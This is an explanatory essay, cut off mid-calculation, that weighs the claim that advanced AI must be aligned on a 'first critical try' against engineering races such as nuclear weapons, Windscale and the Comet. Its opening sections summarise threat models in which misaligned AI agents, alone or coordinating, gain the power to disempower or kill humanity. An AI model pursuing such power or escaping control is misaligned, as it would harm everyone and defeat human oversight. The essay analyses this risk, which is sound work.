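# How often complex technologies work the first time when developers are racing, and what that suggests about advanced AI

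## The question and its terms: first attempts, rivalry and failures that cannot be undone

One argument about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence is based on the history of engineering. According to this argument, people seldom get a complex new technology right the first time they put it to real use, and they do worse when they are racing a competitor. Usually they can recover by studying the failure and trying again, but a serious failure of a very capable AI system might leave nobody able to try again. If all of these claims are true, racing to build such systems is very unwise.

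The historical half of the argument can be checked against earlier engineering races, including those to build the atomic bomb and the jet airliner and to reach the Moon. Some of the first attempts in those races failed badly and some worked.

### Where the claim comes from

The usual source for the claim that advanced AI must work the first time is *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in June 2022. Its third point is that developers must "get alignment right on the 'first critical try'", where alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The try is critical because, in his view, a misaligned system at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everybody, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. He allows that developers can gather all sorts of information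 from weaker systems beforehand, and he doesn't call the problem insoluble. He thinks people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither.

His fourth point is about rivals. The hardware is everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he reckons that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leader therefore cannot wait long, even if it would like to. Yudkowsky treats this time limit and the single try as separate threats, each grave by historical standards even without the other. In a September 2021 chat with researchers, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he had already said that the two could combine if builders who fear that an arms race is about to start push too fast, too early.

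The idea is older than the phrase. According to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher argued that a running AI would resist changes to its final goals, so developers would have one chance to give it the right ones.

In May 2026 Yudkowsky restated the claim in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, evidently irritated at how people had understood it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had accused him of sliding from "you must get it right on the first critical try" to "you can learn nothing before it". Yudkowsky disowns the second claim, writing that developers do learn from earlier systems but will not learn enough. He also asserts, without qualification, that nobody has ever done this sort of thing correctly on the first try, referring to the alignment of a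 superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Two years earlier, by contrast, Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) had pointed out that humans do sometimes get complex technical things right on the first try, as with the Moon landing. Carlsmith says they manage it by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough, until they have good grounds for confidence. This does not flatly contradict Yudkowsky, who could reply that a Moon landing is a different sort of problem. But the disagreement would then depend on how often first attempts succeed, and under what conditions.

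### Six terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | The first use of a technology under the real conditions its builders meant it for, after whatever tests came before | A new tent's first night out in the rain, after a practice run in the living room |
| Critical try | An attempt whose failure would be so severe that nobody could make another | A parachute jump without a reserve |
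| Rivalry | Competition with an identifiable opponent (a firm, a laboratory or a state) for being first or for market share | Two bakeries on one street, each wanting to be first with a new pastry |
| Schedule pressure | Pressure to meet a date, whether or not a rival is its cause | The only baker in town with a wedding cake due on Saturday |
| Representative test | A test whose conditions match real use in the respects that decide whether the system fails | Trying new boots on a wet hill with a full pack, instead of on the shop's carpet |
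| Recoverable failure | A failure after which the developers, or society, can correct the design and try again | A loaf that does not rise, followed by a second loaf with fresh yeast |

"First attempt" is the hardest of these terms to apply, because the count depends on what qualifies as an attempt. Engineers fire a new rocket's engines on test stands many times before its maiden flight, and if those firings count, the flight comes late in a long series that includes many failures. The definition above counts only attempts in real conditions, so the firings are tests and the flight is the first attempt. That still leaves room for judgement. An uncrewed flight, for example, exposes the rocket to real conditions but puts no astronaut at risk.

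Yudkowsky's shoe example raises the same difficulty. A shoemaker gets many tries at a good athletic shoe, but the founder of a shoe company normally gets one try at the company, because the money or the key employees' hope runs out. He calls it a fallacy of composition to argue that a project allows retries because many of the errors within it are survivable. The logic is sound, but it means that the number of attempts depends on the scale one chooses. By Yudkowsky's own count, the war of 1940 was France's second against Germany and its first with the technology of that war. The choice is just as open in AI. One commenter on the essay suggested that the "first critical try" could be the whole project of handing safety research over to AI systems, the first moment at which those systems could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence that they would eventually build.

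It is also unclear when a first attempt ends, because some flaws take time to appear. Yudkowsky notes that reactors of the Chernobyl type ran for many reactor-years before one exploded. For technologies with such flaws, a first attempt has to include the early period of service as well as the first day.

### A sip of water

Every action rests on assumptions, and Carlsmith calls an action a critical try with respect to an assumption if a failure one deems critical would result from that assumption being false. Someone who buys a bottle of water and takes a sip is making a critical try with respect to the assumption that it contains no deadly poison, and could not learn from the mistake if that assumption is false. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. Similarly, a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try with respect to the assumption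 that it will not set off an eruption that ends humanity, and Carlsmith stipulates that there is good evidence it will not.

So a try is critical because of how bad failure would be, however likely or unlikely that failure is. The word "first" also adds less than it seems to. Someone determined never to get an upset stomach from bottled water has to avoid it with every bottle, not just the first.

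Carlsmith adds a point about the phrase "get it right" in a footnote. Suppose the evidence about the volcano were less clear and the experimenter put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. That figure might reflect only ignorance about the volcano, and every way of doing the experiment might in fact be safe, so survival would not necessarily depend on the experimenter's skill. Likewise, a successful first attempt in the historical record may show good engineering, or only that the feared danger never existed.

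A commenter under Carlsmith's post wanted a narrower definition with four conditions: people can trigger some novel process, they probably can't or won't stop it once it starts, the odds of doom rise greatly if it goes badly, and there is a significant chance that it does go badly. The last condition excludes the sip of water, but it also means that applying the term requires knowing the odds of failure, which are in dispute. The wide definition is more useful for studying how often such failures happen, though it settles little.

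For AI, Carlsmith ties the term to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. A single AI agent might have this ability, or a set of agents might have it only if they coordinated. A set of agents might also disempower humanity without coordinating, if each grabbed for power during the same period, whether short or long. He thinks developers and governments could perhaps prevent the single-agent case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system, but that the coordinated case is harder to avoid. He also doubts that there has to be a sharp moment, since each new system might just have somewhat better odds of success than the last. Whether a first critical try ever happens therefore depends partly on the people building the systems.

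### Tests that match and failures that last

The 2026 essay leans on two Mars probes, and they show what is hard about testing and about repair.

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth can reproduce the vacuum but not the eleven months of weightlessness, which on this account helped cause the loss. A test can match real use in nearly every respect and still miss one that decides whether the system fails, which is why the definition of a representative test refers to those respects. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book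 by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, describes the equivalent worry about superintelligence, that developers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill them, and the ideas then have to work on systems that are strong enough to do so.

Engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair it remotely, and it worked on the surface of Mars for six years. In November 1982, controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The new code overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact because the mistake had cut off the only channel through which they could have corrected it.

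Yet NASA later sent other probes to Mars. Yudkowsky grants the point for Mars Observer: the mission was a single shot for a scientist who had staked part of a career on it, but obviously not for humanity. Whether a failure is recoverable depends on whose next attempt is meant. His third example, the Maginot Line, is the hardest to classify. France began the fortifications in 1929, judged that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, and fell in 1940 to an attack through that forest. The generals who had relied on the line got no chance to extend it, but France was independent again within five years. On the strict definition, then, none of the essay's three main examples was a critical try for the society that suffered it. They show how single shots fail, but no historical case could show what a failure without survivors is like.

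"Recoverable" is a cold term because it describes only what happens to the design. A failure can be recoverable in this sense even if it kills passengers or test crews.

### Three questions and eight cases

The argument combines three questions that need separate evidence: how often first attempts fail, whether rivalry makes failure likelier, and whether anyone can repair the failure afterwards. A technology that fails on half of its first attempts may waste money but does little lasting harm if developers can always try again. If failure is irreversible and would destroy everything, even a failure rate of one in a hundred means a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, and a race that doubles the rate raises that to 2 per cent. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Yudkowsky's account of the Mars Observer failure mentions no rival. The French built the Maginot Line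 against a rival, but they had eleven years to prepare, so haste was hardly the main problem.

Yudkowsky is less pessimistic about how often complex projects succeed than his title suggests. He writes that aerospace engineers' methods produce space probes that succeed more often than not, and he attributes this partly to good engineers turning down projects that nobody yet knows how to do. A success rate therefore reflects which projects people attempt as well as how well they carry them out. This is one of several selection effects that make hand-picked examples a poor guide to how often projects succeed. Counting every project in a class is a better guide.

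Hand-picked cases are better suited to the question of rivalry, provided that they meet some conditions. The participants should have had an opponent they could name at the time. Each case should have an official inquiry or a good archive, because linking a race to an error takes details, such as a test that managers skipped or a launch date that nobody dared to move. Having a rival does little to show that the race caused an error, since unhurried engineers make mistakes too, so for each error we have to ask what would probably have gone wrong anyway. The set also has to include successes, because looking only at disasters would make any technology seem hopeless.

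Eight cases broadly meet these conditions: the early nuclear weapons programmes, the de Havilland Comet, the polio vaccine of 1955, the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020, the Moon race, the Boeing 737 MAX, driverless cars and the laboratories now building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The successes include the first atomic test, the Saturn V rocket and the Covid-19 vaccines. The AI laboratories fit least well, because their record is short and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

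One objection to all such comparisons, raised by a commenter on *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2*, is that cases where engineers chose iteration over perfection are no evidence about projects that have to be perfect the first time. The objection is fair, because a team that can afford another rocket may sensibly risk losing the first one, and its failure then reveals little about how the same people would have done with only one attempt. The failures that bear most on AI are those in which the builders badly wanted the first attempt to work, believed it would, and were wrong.

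## Nuclear weapons programmes, 1942 to 1957: Trinity, Castle Bravo and the Windscale fire

The designers of the first atomic bombs couldn't start by testing miniature ones, because the chain reaction dies out below a certain mass of uranium or plutonium. They therefore relied heavily on calculation. In 1942 physicists on the American project correctly concluded that an atomic explosion couldn't set the whole atmosphere burning. Twelve years later the Los Alamos laboratory, which had designed the first bombs, forecast the power of a hydrogen bomb called Bravo and was wrong by a factor of about three. The philosopher Ord (2022) compares the two calculations in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. He is worried that the physicists got the second one wrong even though they had spent longer on it and knew more about the reactions involved.

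### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to think about bomb design. They discussed a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion (the splitting of heavy nuclei) would make light nuclei fuse and release still more energy. Edward Teller asked whether the nitrogen in the air might fuse in the same way. Hans Bethe, who was in the room and later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the scene in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer got "quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to fuse and found it "just incredibly unlikely". But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton, according to his memoirs, agreed with Oppenheimer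 that they needed further experiments to be sure.

The written version now open to the public is a formerly secret Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from 1946, a year after the first test, so the wartime reasoning may have differed in detail. The report compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen would add energy to a mass of hot air with the rate at which that air would lose energy.

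To calculate the gain, they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured. They estimated it from the size of the nucleus, assuming that every sufficiently violent collision led to fusion. They also assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts. That is the yield when two nitrogen nuclei become a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which releases more energy than the other likely outcomes.

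The main loss is radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays as the charged nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air. Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

A burning region can keep itself going only if this ratio falls below 1. The ratio is in the thousands at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at around 10 million electronvolts, or roughly a hundred billion degrees.

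The margin of 1.6 is more reassuring than it sounds, because the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure and because it applies at a temperature that no bomb could produce. Wiescher and Langanke say that a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius all at once, because the helium nuclei would travel that far before losing their energy. That would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

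The 1946 report also covers the case where the hot region traps its radiation. Filling that region with radiation at the required temperature would take vastly more energy than the reactions could supply. This case matters because a real fireball is opaque at first, as Wiescher and Langanke mention, so the assumption of transparency looks weak.

Still, the report's conclusion leaves open the possibility of some more complicated way of burning, and it calls for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists measured the likelihood of fusion with an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for the purpose, and found it lower than the 1946 report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why anyone wanted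 them.

Bethe told Horgan that before the first test he had been completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, saying that nobody could call ignition impossible without data on the reaction. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a motive for saying so. Bethe's confidence still seems mostly justified, because the calculation already assumed something close to the worst possible value for the reaction, which made the missing measurement matter much less.

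This is also why the well-known odds of "three in a million" are suspect. They come from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, and accounts of it differ. Horgan's account puts the chance at slightly less than one in three million. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives three in a million, about nine times as high, from a 1975 article by the physicist H. C. Dudley. In Buck's own account, the number seems to have been the risk above which Compton would have stopped the project. Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance whatever of ignition. The physics supports Bethe at least in that dividing a rate of loss by a rate of gain does not produce a probability. Any probability would have to be the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

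That is the chance Ord cares about. He gives the team credit for taking the idea seriously when others might have dismissed it, but he thinks they checked it in poor conditions. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the checking very much wanted the bomb to be safe to build. He would have liked a second group to work through the problem independently, and a red team to argue against going ahead.

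Rivalry with Germany was at its height in 1942, but it doesn't seem to have made anyone skip the check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Compton remembered thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending mankind. The race did cause the secrecy, and it limited what stopping could have achieved. Ord points out that if Teller had been right about the danger, a secret German project could have set off the same disaster. The Germans also worried about a chain reaction that would not stop. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether this could happen.

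### Trinity, the first attempt that worked

The Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, was the first attempt to detonate a nuclear device, at full scale and in the open air. The device worked, exploding with a force of about 20 kilotons of TNT.

Los Alamos had two designs. The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another, and Ord rates it as easy to design by the programme's standards. The laboratory was so sure of it that nobody exploded one before an American crew dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The plutonium bomb was far harder because it needed implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the core evenly from every side within millionths of a second. Both designs worked the first time, but the uranium bomb is the clearer example of a first attempt because it was used without a full test.

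Engineers could test nearly everything about the implosion bomb except the nuclear explosion. For more than a year they fired explosives around cores of ordinary metal and followed the collapse with X-rays and other instruments. Other groups brought plutonium close to a chain reaction to find out how much the bomb needed. In May 1945 the crew at the Trinity site set off about 100 tons of ordinary explosive as a rehearsal. Two days before the Trinity test, colleagues fired a full-size copy of the bomb without its plutonium, and the readings suggested that the design would fail. Hans Bethe then checked the analysis and showed that the measurements could not distinguish a good implosion from a bad one.

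Nobody could rehearse the last step, and the physicists' guesses about it varied widely. In their betting pool on the yield, Oppenheimer chose 300 tons and Teller 45,000. Bethe told Horgan that his own worry on the day was the initiator, the small neutron source that starts the chain reaction, because he had been closely involved in its design. The laboratory had prepared for a dud, which would have been a recoverable failure. It had ordered an enormous steel vessel to save the plutonium if the bomb fizzled, though the crew did not use it in the end.

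Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. The project still had a deadline, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the United States had a working bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept to the date despite a night of thunderstorms and delayed the test by only an hour and a half.

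This was a rushed first attempt at something extremely difficult, and it succeeded. Money explains much of that success. At its peak the programme employed one American in every thousand, and Ord describes how its managers repeatedly pursued every promising route at once instead of betting on the best one. The first bombs of each type were ready within three days of each other. Few projects can afford to pursue so many routes at once, and this one could because it was in a race.

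Haste also led the Americans to give up early on centrifuges for separating uranium. After the war, small teams made them work with fairly minor changes, and they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Secrecy between rivals did more damage. British and German physicists both mismeasured graphite and wrongly ruled it out for reactors. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but nobody told the Germans, who kept relying on heavy water from a single source that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

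### Castle Bravo

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In January 1950 Truman approved faster work on a hydrogen bomb, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers saw no valid military use for such a weapon. The first full-scale device, Mike, exploded in November 1952 with a force of 10.4 megatons, about what its designers had expected. Mike was far too cumbersome to use as a weapon. Bravo, the first shot of the 1954 Operation Castle test series, tested a more compact type of device that an aircraft could carry.

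Castle Bravo's main fuel was lithium, a mix of lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this reaction and assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing. They had removed much of the lithium-7, but plenty remained, and in the explosion fast neutrons split it, producing more tritium. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. He gives the expected yield as 5 megatons, though the usual figure in other histories is 6. Bravo produced 15 megatons, more than 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American designers afterwards made lithium-7 the standard main ingredient.

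Both calculations needed a figure for how readily a nucleus reacts, which the physicists did not have. They assumed a value near the highest plausible one for nitrogen and zero for lithium-7. An error in the nitrogen value would therefore make the real danger smaller than forecast, whereas an error in the lithium-7 value could only make the explosion larger than predicted.

The yield was less of a shock than the usual story suggests, however. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for the US Defense Department from the task force's records, cites a message of 18 February 1954 in which the Los Alamos designers gave 15 megatons as the upper limit. They did not expect a yield that large, but they said that safety planning should allow for it. This worst-case estimate was good, although their best estimate was badly wrong. The task force's policy was to protect people against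 the largest possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had earlier told his staff to space the aircraft for a yield even larger than 15 megatons, which Kunkle and Ristvet think may have saved lives.

#### The fallout on Rongelap and the Lucky Dragon

Bravo exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Within hours, radioactive ash was falling on inhabited atolls to the east. The task force evacuated Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik, but only after people had lived in the fallout for about two days. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 islanders with excessive exposure. People on Rongelap, the worst-hit Marshallese community, suffered burns and lost hair, and many later developed thyroid tumours.

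The ash also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was 80 miles east of the test site, according to the Nuclear Museum. The ash began falling about an hour and a half after the explosion and exposed all 23 crew members to radiation. One of them died several months later. Searches before the test had failed to spot the boat.

Ord writes that the extra yield from the lithium mistake greatly increased the irradiated area, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history of the Castle tests mentions the unexpected yield together with the unexpectedly wide spread of the particles. Kunkle and Ristvet, however, argue that a bomb of the planned size would still have contaminated the atolls, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud depend only weakly on yield. A later shot in the series, Union, yielded 7 megatons, not far above Bravo's forecast, and its cloud rose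 to 94,000 feet and spread 45 miles across in ten minutes. Every Castle test at Bikini left some contamination on Rongelap. This evidence is fairly persuasive that fallout would have reached the islands anyway, but weaker on how much, and Kunkle and Ristvet themselves say that the high yield made things worse.

Bravo's location also caused problems. The device stood on a reef because the scientists wanted many measurements and needed solid ground for the instruments. The explosion sucked up coral, and heavy coral particles fall back to earth quickly. The task force used barges for four of the six Castle shots, partly to avoid this. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission blamed a shift in the winds, but the Air Force's weather officers protested that the winds had been close to the forecast.

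The forecasters had little to work from. They had scaled up fallout data from a surface explosion in Nevada thousands of times smaller than Bravo, the sort of extrapolation that would mislead makers of polio vaccine a year later. Mike was the only earlier test of similar size, and it had left so little measurable fallout that the scientists were puzzled. Before Mike, the planners had cleared everyone off Eniwetok Atoll and put the people of the nearest inhabited atoll on a ship, but before Bravo they left the people of Rongelap at home. Mike's low fallout may have reassured them, though this is a guess.

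#### What the race had to do with it

Without the Soviet Union there would probably have been no Bravo in 1954, but that doesn't show that the race caused the lithium mistake. The designers had had about four years, and a wrong assumption can survive a long time if nobody questions it. Ord doesn't blame a deadline for the mistake, and a less hurried Los Alamos could easily have made it too. With an extra year, somebody might have measured lithium-7 properly, or the time might have been used for other work.

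Rivalry had more to do with the harm to bystanders, mostly through secrecy. Kunkle and Ristvet write that the tight security introduced for the tests of 1948 set a precedent that harmed every later operation in the Pacific. They also explain that the government set up the "Danger Area" around the test site to stop foreign ships and aircraft from learning how powerful the bombs were, although many people have taken it for the zone of expected fallout. An early version of the boundary ran just west of Rongelap and would have cut the islanders off from a neighbouring atoll where they fished and gathered breadfruit. Strict enforcement might have meant moving them away. The Navy decided that the islanders were no threat to security and shifted the line to suit them, which left them in the path of the fallout.

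Despite the race, the task force did not test everything it could. Bravo's success made another Los Alamos device, already assembled in the Pacific, obsolete. Ogle and the scientific director, Alvin Graves, cancelled its test and sent the pieces home because they saw too little reason for what might have been the largest American explosion ever.

#### Koon, the rival laboratory's failure

The same series also included a test that yielded far less than predicted. In 1952 the government had opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, largely at Teller's urging, to compete with Los Alamos. Livermore's first two tests, in Nevada in 1953, both fizzled. Its first hydrogen device, Koon, exploded at Bikini five weeks after Bravo and yielded about 110 kilotons, roughly a tenth of what its designers expected. The result also showed that the device for a later shot would not work,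 so the task force cancelled that shot too, although the device was ready to fire.

This rivalry was between two laboratories on the same side, and it probably did some harm. Livermore's role was to try ideas that Los Alamos would not, and a new laboratory with something to prove tends to pick ambitious designs. But an unhurried team might also have failed with such a new device, since even Los Alamos, with ten more years of experience, had just missed its own forecast by a wide margin. Koon's explosion was smaller than predicted, not larger. Livermore learned from the failure and within a few years was designing warheads for the Navy's submarine missiles.

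### The Windscale fire

At Windscale, on the coast of Cumberland in north-west England, schedule pressure changed the design of the reactors. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, so Britain set out to build its own bomb and needed plutonium quickly. Its engineers built two reactors, or "piles". Each was a huge stack of graphite blocks with channels running through it, and workers pushed cartridges of uranium sealed in aluminium into the channels. Fans cooled the reactor by blowing air through the channels and straight up a tall chimney.

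John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research establishment, worried about radioactive dust and insisted on filters. The builders had already started on the chimneys, so they had to put the filters at the top. This was expensive and awkward, and people called the filters Cockcroft's Folly.

The piles started up in 1950 and 1951 and made the plutonium for Britain's first atomic test, in October 1952. A month before that test, one of them heated up for no obvious reason. The heat came from energy stored in its graphite. Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of position, and each displaced atom stores a little energy, which it releases as heat when it slips back. Physicists call this Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, who had predicted the effect. If enough of it builds up, it can escape all at once. The operators therefore released it on purpose every so often, by cutting the cooling and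 letting the pile warm up until the atoms moved back. They did this eight times before October 1957, and no two releases went quite the same way.

Meanwhile the government had decided to build a hydrogen bomb. By 1957 public alarm about fallout had made an international ban on testing look likely, and Harold Macmillan's government wanted a proven weapon before a ban took effect, partly to persuade Washington to share its secrets again. The bomb designers wanted tritium, which Britain could make in the Windscale piles. The staff loaded cartridges containing an alloy of lithium and magnesium, which burns fiercely if it gets hot enough. To get more tritium from each cartridge, engineers used more of the alloy and less protective metal. They also trimmed the aluminium cooling fins on the uranium cartridges, because aluminium absorbs neutrons. The operators also waited longer between releases,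 so more energy built up in the graphite.

On 7 October 1957 the operators began the ninth release, in Pile No. 1. By the next morning the instruments showed the graphite cooling, as if the release were dying out too soon, so they heated the pile a second time, as they had done before. But the thermometers were placed where the pile was hottest in normal running, and the hottest places during a release were elsewhere, so the operators didn't know that some of the graphite and fuel was far hotter than the readings showed.

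On 10 October monitors picked up radioactivity in the chimney. Workers opened a plug in the face of the pile and saw the cartridges glowing red. About 150 channels were on fire. The crew pushed out fuel with scaffolding poles to make a firebreak and then tried carbon dioxide, which had no effect. On the morning of 11 October they turned on water hoses, knowing that water on burning metal might cause an explosion. The fire went out only after Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, shut off the air.

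The filters caught much of the radioactive dust but little of the iodine, which was mostly gas. Iodine collects in milk and then in the thyroid gland, so the authorities poured away the milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland for several weeks. Officials estimated the release of iodine-131 at about 740 terabecquerels (one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second). A 2007 reanalysis by John Garland and Richard Wakeford raised this to about 1,800. Estimates of the harm have also risen, from a few dozen cancer deaths in studies from the early 1980s to about 240 cancer cases, perhaps half of them fatal, after the 2007 revision. All these estimates multiply small doses across a large population, so the individual cases cannot be identified, and the true number could be considerably lower or higher.

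William Penney, who led the British bomb designers, held an inquiry and reported before the end of October. He concluded that the second heating had come too soon and too fast, and that it had probably burst a uranium cartridge, which then caught fire. Later investigators have suspected the lithium and magnesium cartridges instead. Macmillan refused to publish the full report because he was negotiating with the Americans and feared that it would shake their confidence in British competence. The government instead issued a summary in which it admitted that the instruments were poor and blamed the staff's judgement. The full report came out in 1988. Officials had also kept quiet about polonium, which the pile was making for bombs and which escaped in the fire. Public estimates of the harm did not include it until 1983.

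Of the failures in these programmes, the Windscale fire has the best evidence of pressure behind it. The lighter cartridges, the trimmed fins and the longer gaps between releases all came from the demand for more bomb material, and the tritium had to be produced by a deadline. The choice of air cooling, which supplied the fire with oxygen and let the smoke escape, also resulted from the hurry of the 1940s.

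Without the deadline, the pile would still have had its Wigner energy and badly placed thermometers. If Penney was right about the cause, a pile full of ordinary uranium cartridges could have caught fire after the same second heating. If the lithium cartridges started the fire, the hydrogen bomb programme was much more directly to blame. Either way, the pressure made a fire more likely and probably made it worse, in a reactor that its operators did not understand well enough to heat safely. Britain exploded its first megaton-range hydrogen bomb on 8 November 1957, four weeks after the fire, and the pause in testing that the government had been racing to beat began about a year later.

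## The de Havilland Comet, 1949 to 1954

In these years Britain was also in a commercial race to put the first jet airliner into service. De Havilland, a private aircraft maker, won it with the Comet, which began carrying passengers in May 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing everyone on board. The company had tested the cabin well beyond what the rules required, and the tests had suggested it would outlast the aircraft's planned life.

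### Britain's lead

During the Second World War, American firms supplied most of the Allies' transport aircraft, while de Havilland built only military aircraft. This gave the Americans a long lead in propeller airliners. De Havilland's chief designer, Ronald Bishop, later told a public inquiry that the company saw little point in producing another conventional airliner. It had experience with jet fighters and owned an engine company, so it thought it could build something more advanced. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), design work began in September 1946. In January 1947 the Ministry of Supply and the state airline, BOAC, agreed to buy the aircraft without waiting for a prototype, so the factory could start preparing at once.

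The Comet prototype first flew in July 1949. Its closest rival, Canada's Avro Jetliner, first flew two weeks later but never reached production. Boeing did not fly a prototype jet transport until July 1954, and its 707 entered service in October 1958, more than six years after the Comet did.

To carry a worthwhile load over a worthwhile distance, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as the airliners of the day. People can't breathe properly at that height, so the cabin had to hold air at the pressure found at about 8,000 feet. The pressure difference between inside and outside was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 per cent more than usual. The structure also had to be as light as possible, so it had a thin skin of aluminium alloy, and de Havilland glued many of the stiffening strips to the skin instead of riveting them. The designers otherwise kept to established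 methods, but they knew they were going beyond anyone's experience and decided to test every part of the cabin.

### Metal fatigue

Metal can break under a load much smaller than it could bear once, if the load is repeated often enough. Engineers call this fatigue. A paper clip, for example, snaps after a dozen or so bends. A tiny crack starts where the stress is highest and grows slightly each time the load returns, until the remaining metal can't carry the load. An airliner's cabin goes through one such cycle on every flight, as the air inside pushes the walls outwards during the climb and pushes less during the descent.

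The closer the stress comes to the metal's breaking strength, the fewer repetitions the metal will survive. Steel can survive any number of repetitions if the stress is low enough, but aluminium alloys generally can't. Stress is also uneven across the skin of a pressurised cabin. The skin is in tension, and the tension has to pass around any opening, so stress concentrates at the corners. A rivet hole near a corner raises the stress further.

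Even among cabins built to the same drawings, the strongest may survive at least nine times as many cycles at high stress as the weakest. A single test cannot show where in that range its specimen falls.

### The test that misled

The rules required a cabin to show no permanent distortion at 1.33 times its working pressure and to hold together at twice that pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested it to twice. The company believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in normal use, and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical standards for British airliners, agreed.

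De Havilland used two sections of cabin for these tests. It pressurised the front section, which was 26 feet long, about 30 times to well above working pressure, and then another 2,000 times to slightly above it. By mid-1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, work on military transports had begun to cast doubt on the idea that strength alone protected a cabin against fatigue. In June 1953 the Board proposed that makers pressurise their cabins 15,000 times. De Havilland resumed testing the front section, and its skin cracked at the corner of a window in September, after about 18,000 cycles in all. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and none had yet made many more than 800, so the margin looked ample.

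However, the earlier overpressure had changed the specimen. Later measurements put the stress at the edge of a window corner at about 43,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight, and the alloy's breaking strength was about 65,000. Doubling the pressure should have doubled the stress to 86,000 and torn the corner open. Since the section had survived, de Havilland argued at the inquiry that the measurements were unreliable. The inquiry's three engineering assessors instead attributed its survival to the metal at the corner stretching rather than breaking.

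A simplified calculation, with an invented figure for the point at which the alloy starts to stretch permanently, shows why this matters. Suppose that point is 55,000 pounds per square inch:

1. At double pressure, the corner stretches and its stress stops at about 55,000. The metal around it is under less stress and stretches like a spring.
2. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding metal springs back, but the corner is now slightly too long for its place, so its surroundings squeeze it. Its stress falls by the full 86,000, to minus 31,000, which means that it is in compression.
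3. At the next normal pressurisation the stress rises by 43,000, which brings it to only 12,000 of tension.

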